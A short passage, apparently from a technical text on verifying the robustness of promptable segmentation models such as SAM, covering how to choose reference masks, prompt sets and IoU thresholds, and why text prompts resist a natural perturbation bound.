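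A guarantee also needs a reference mask. As with boxes, this can be the model's own output for the clean image, here with the original prompt. That may be too strict when the prompt changes. A click on a sleeve could mean the sleeve, the coat or the whole person, so two nearby clicks can have different correct masks. The reference can instead be a mask drawn by a person, as in the examples Zhou and colleagues show. Q should then contain only prompts that clearly refer to the object in that mask, and P can require a minimum IoU with the mask, as for boxes. The minimum IoU also rules out an empty mask. *BREPS* describes a 2024 attack in which one pattern, pasted onto any image, could make SAM return an empty mask for any prompt.

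Changes to text are harder to bound because words have no natural ε. Replacing "car" with "automobile" should not change the mask, but replacing it with "vehicle" should add any buses in the image.
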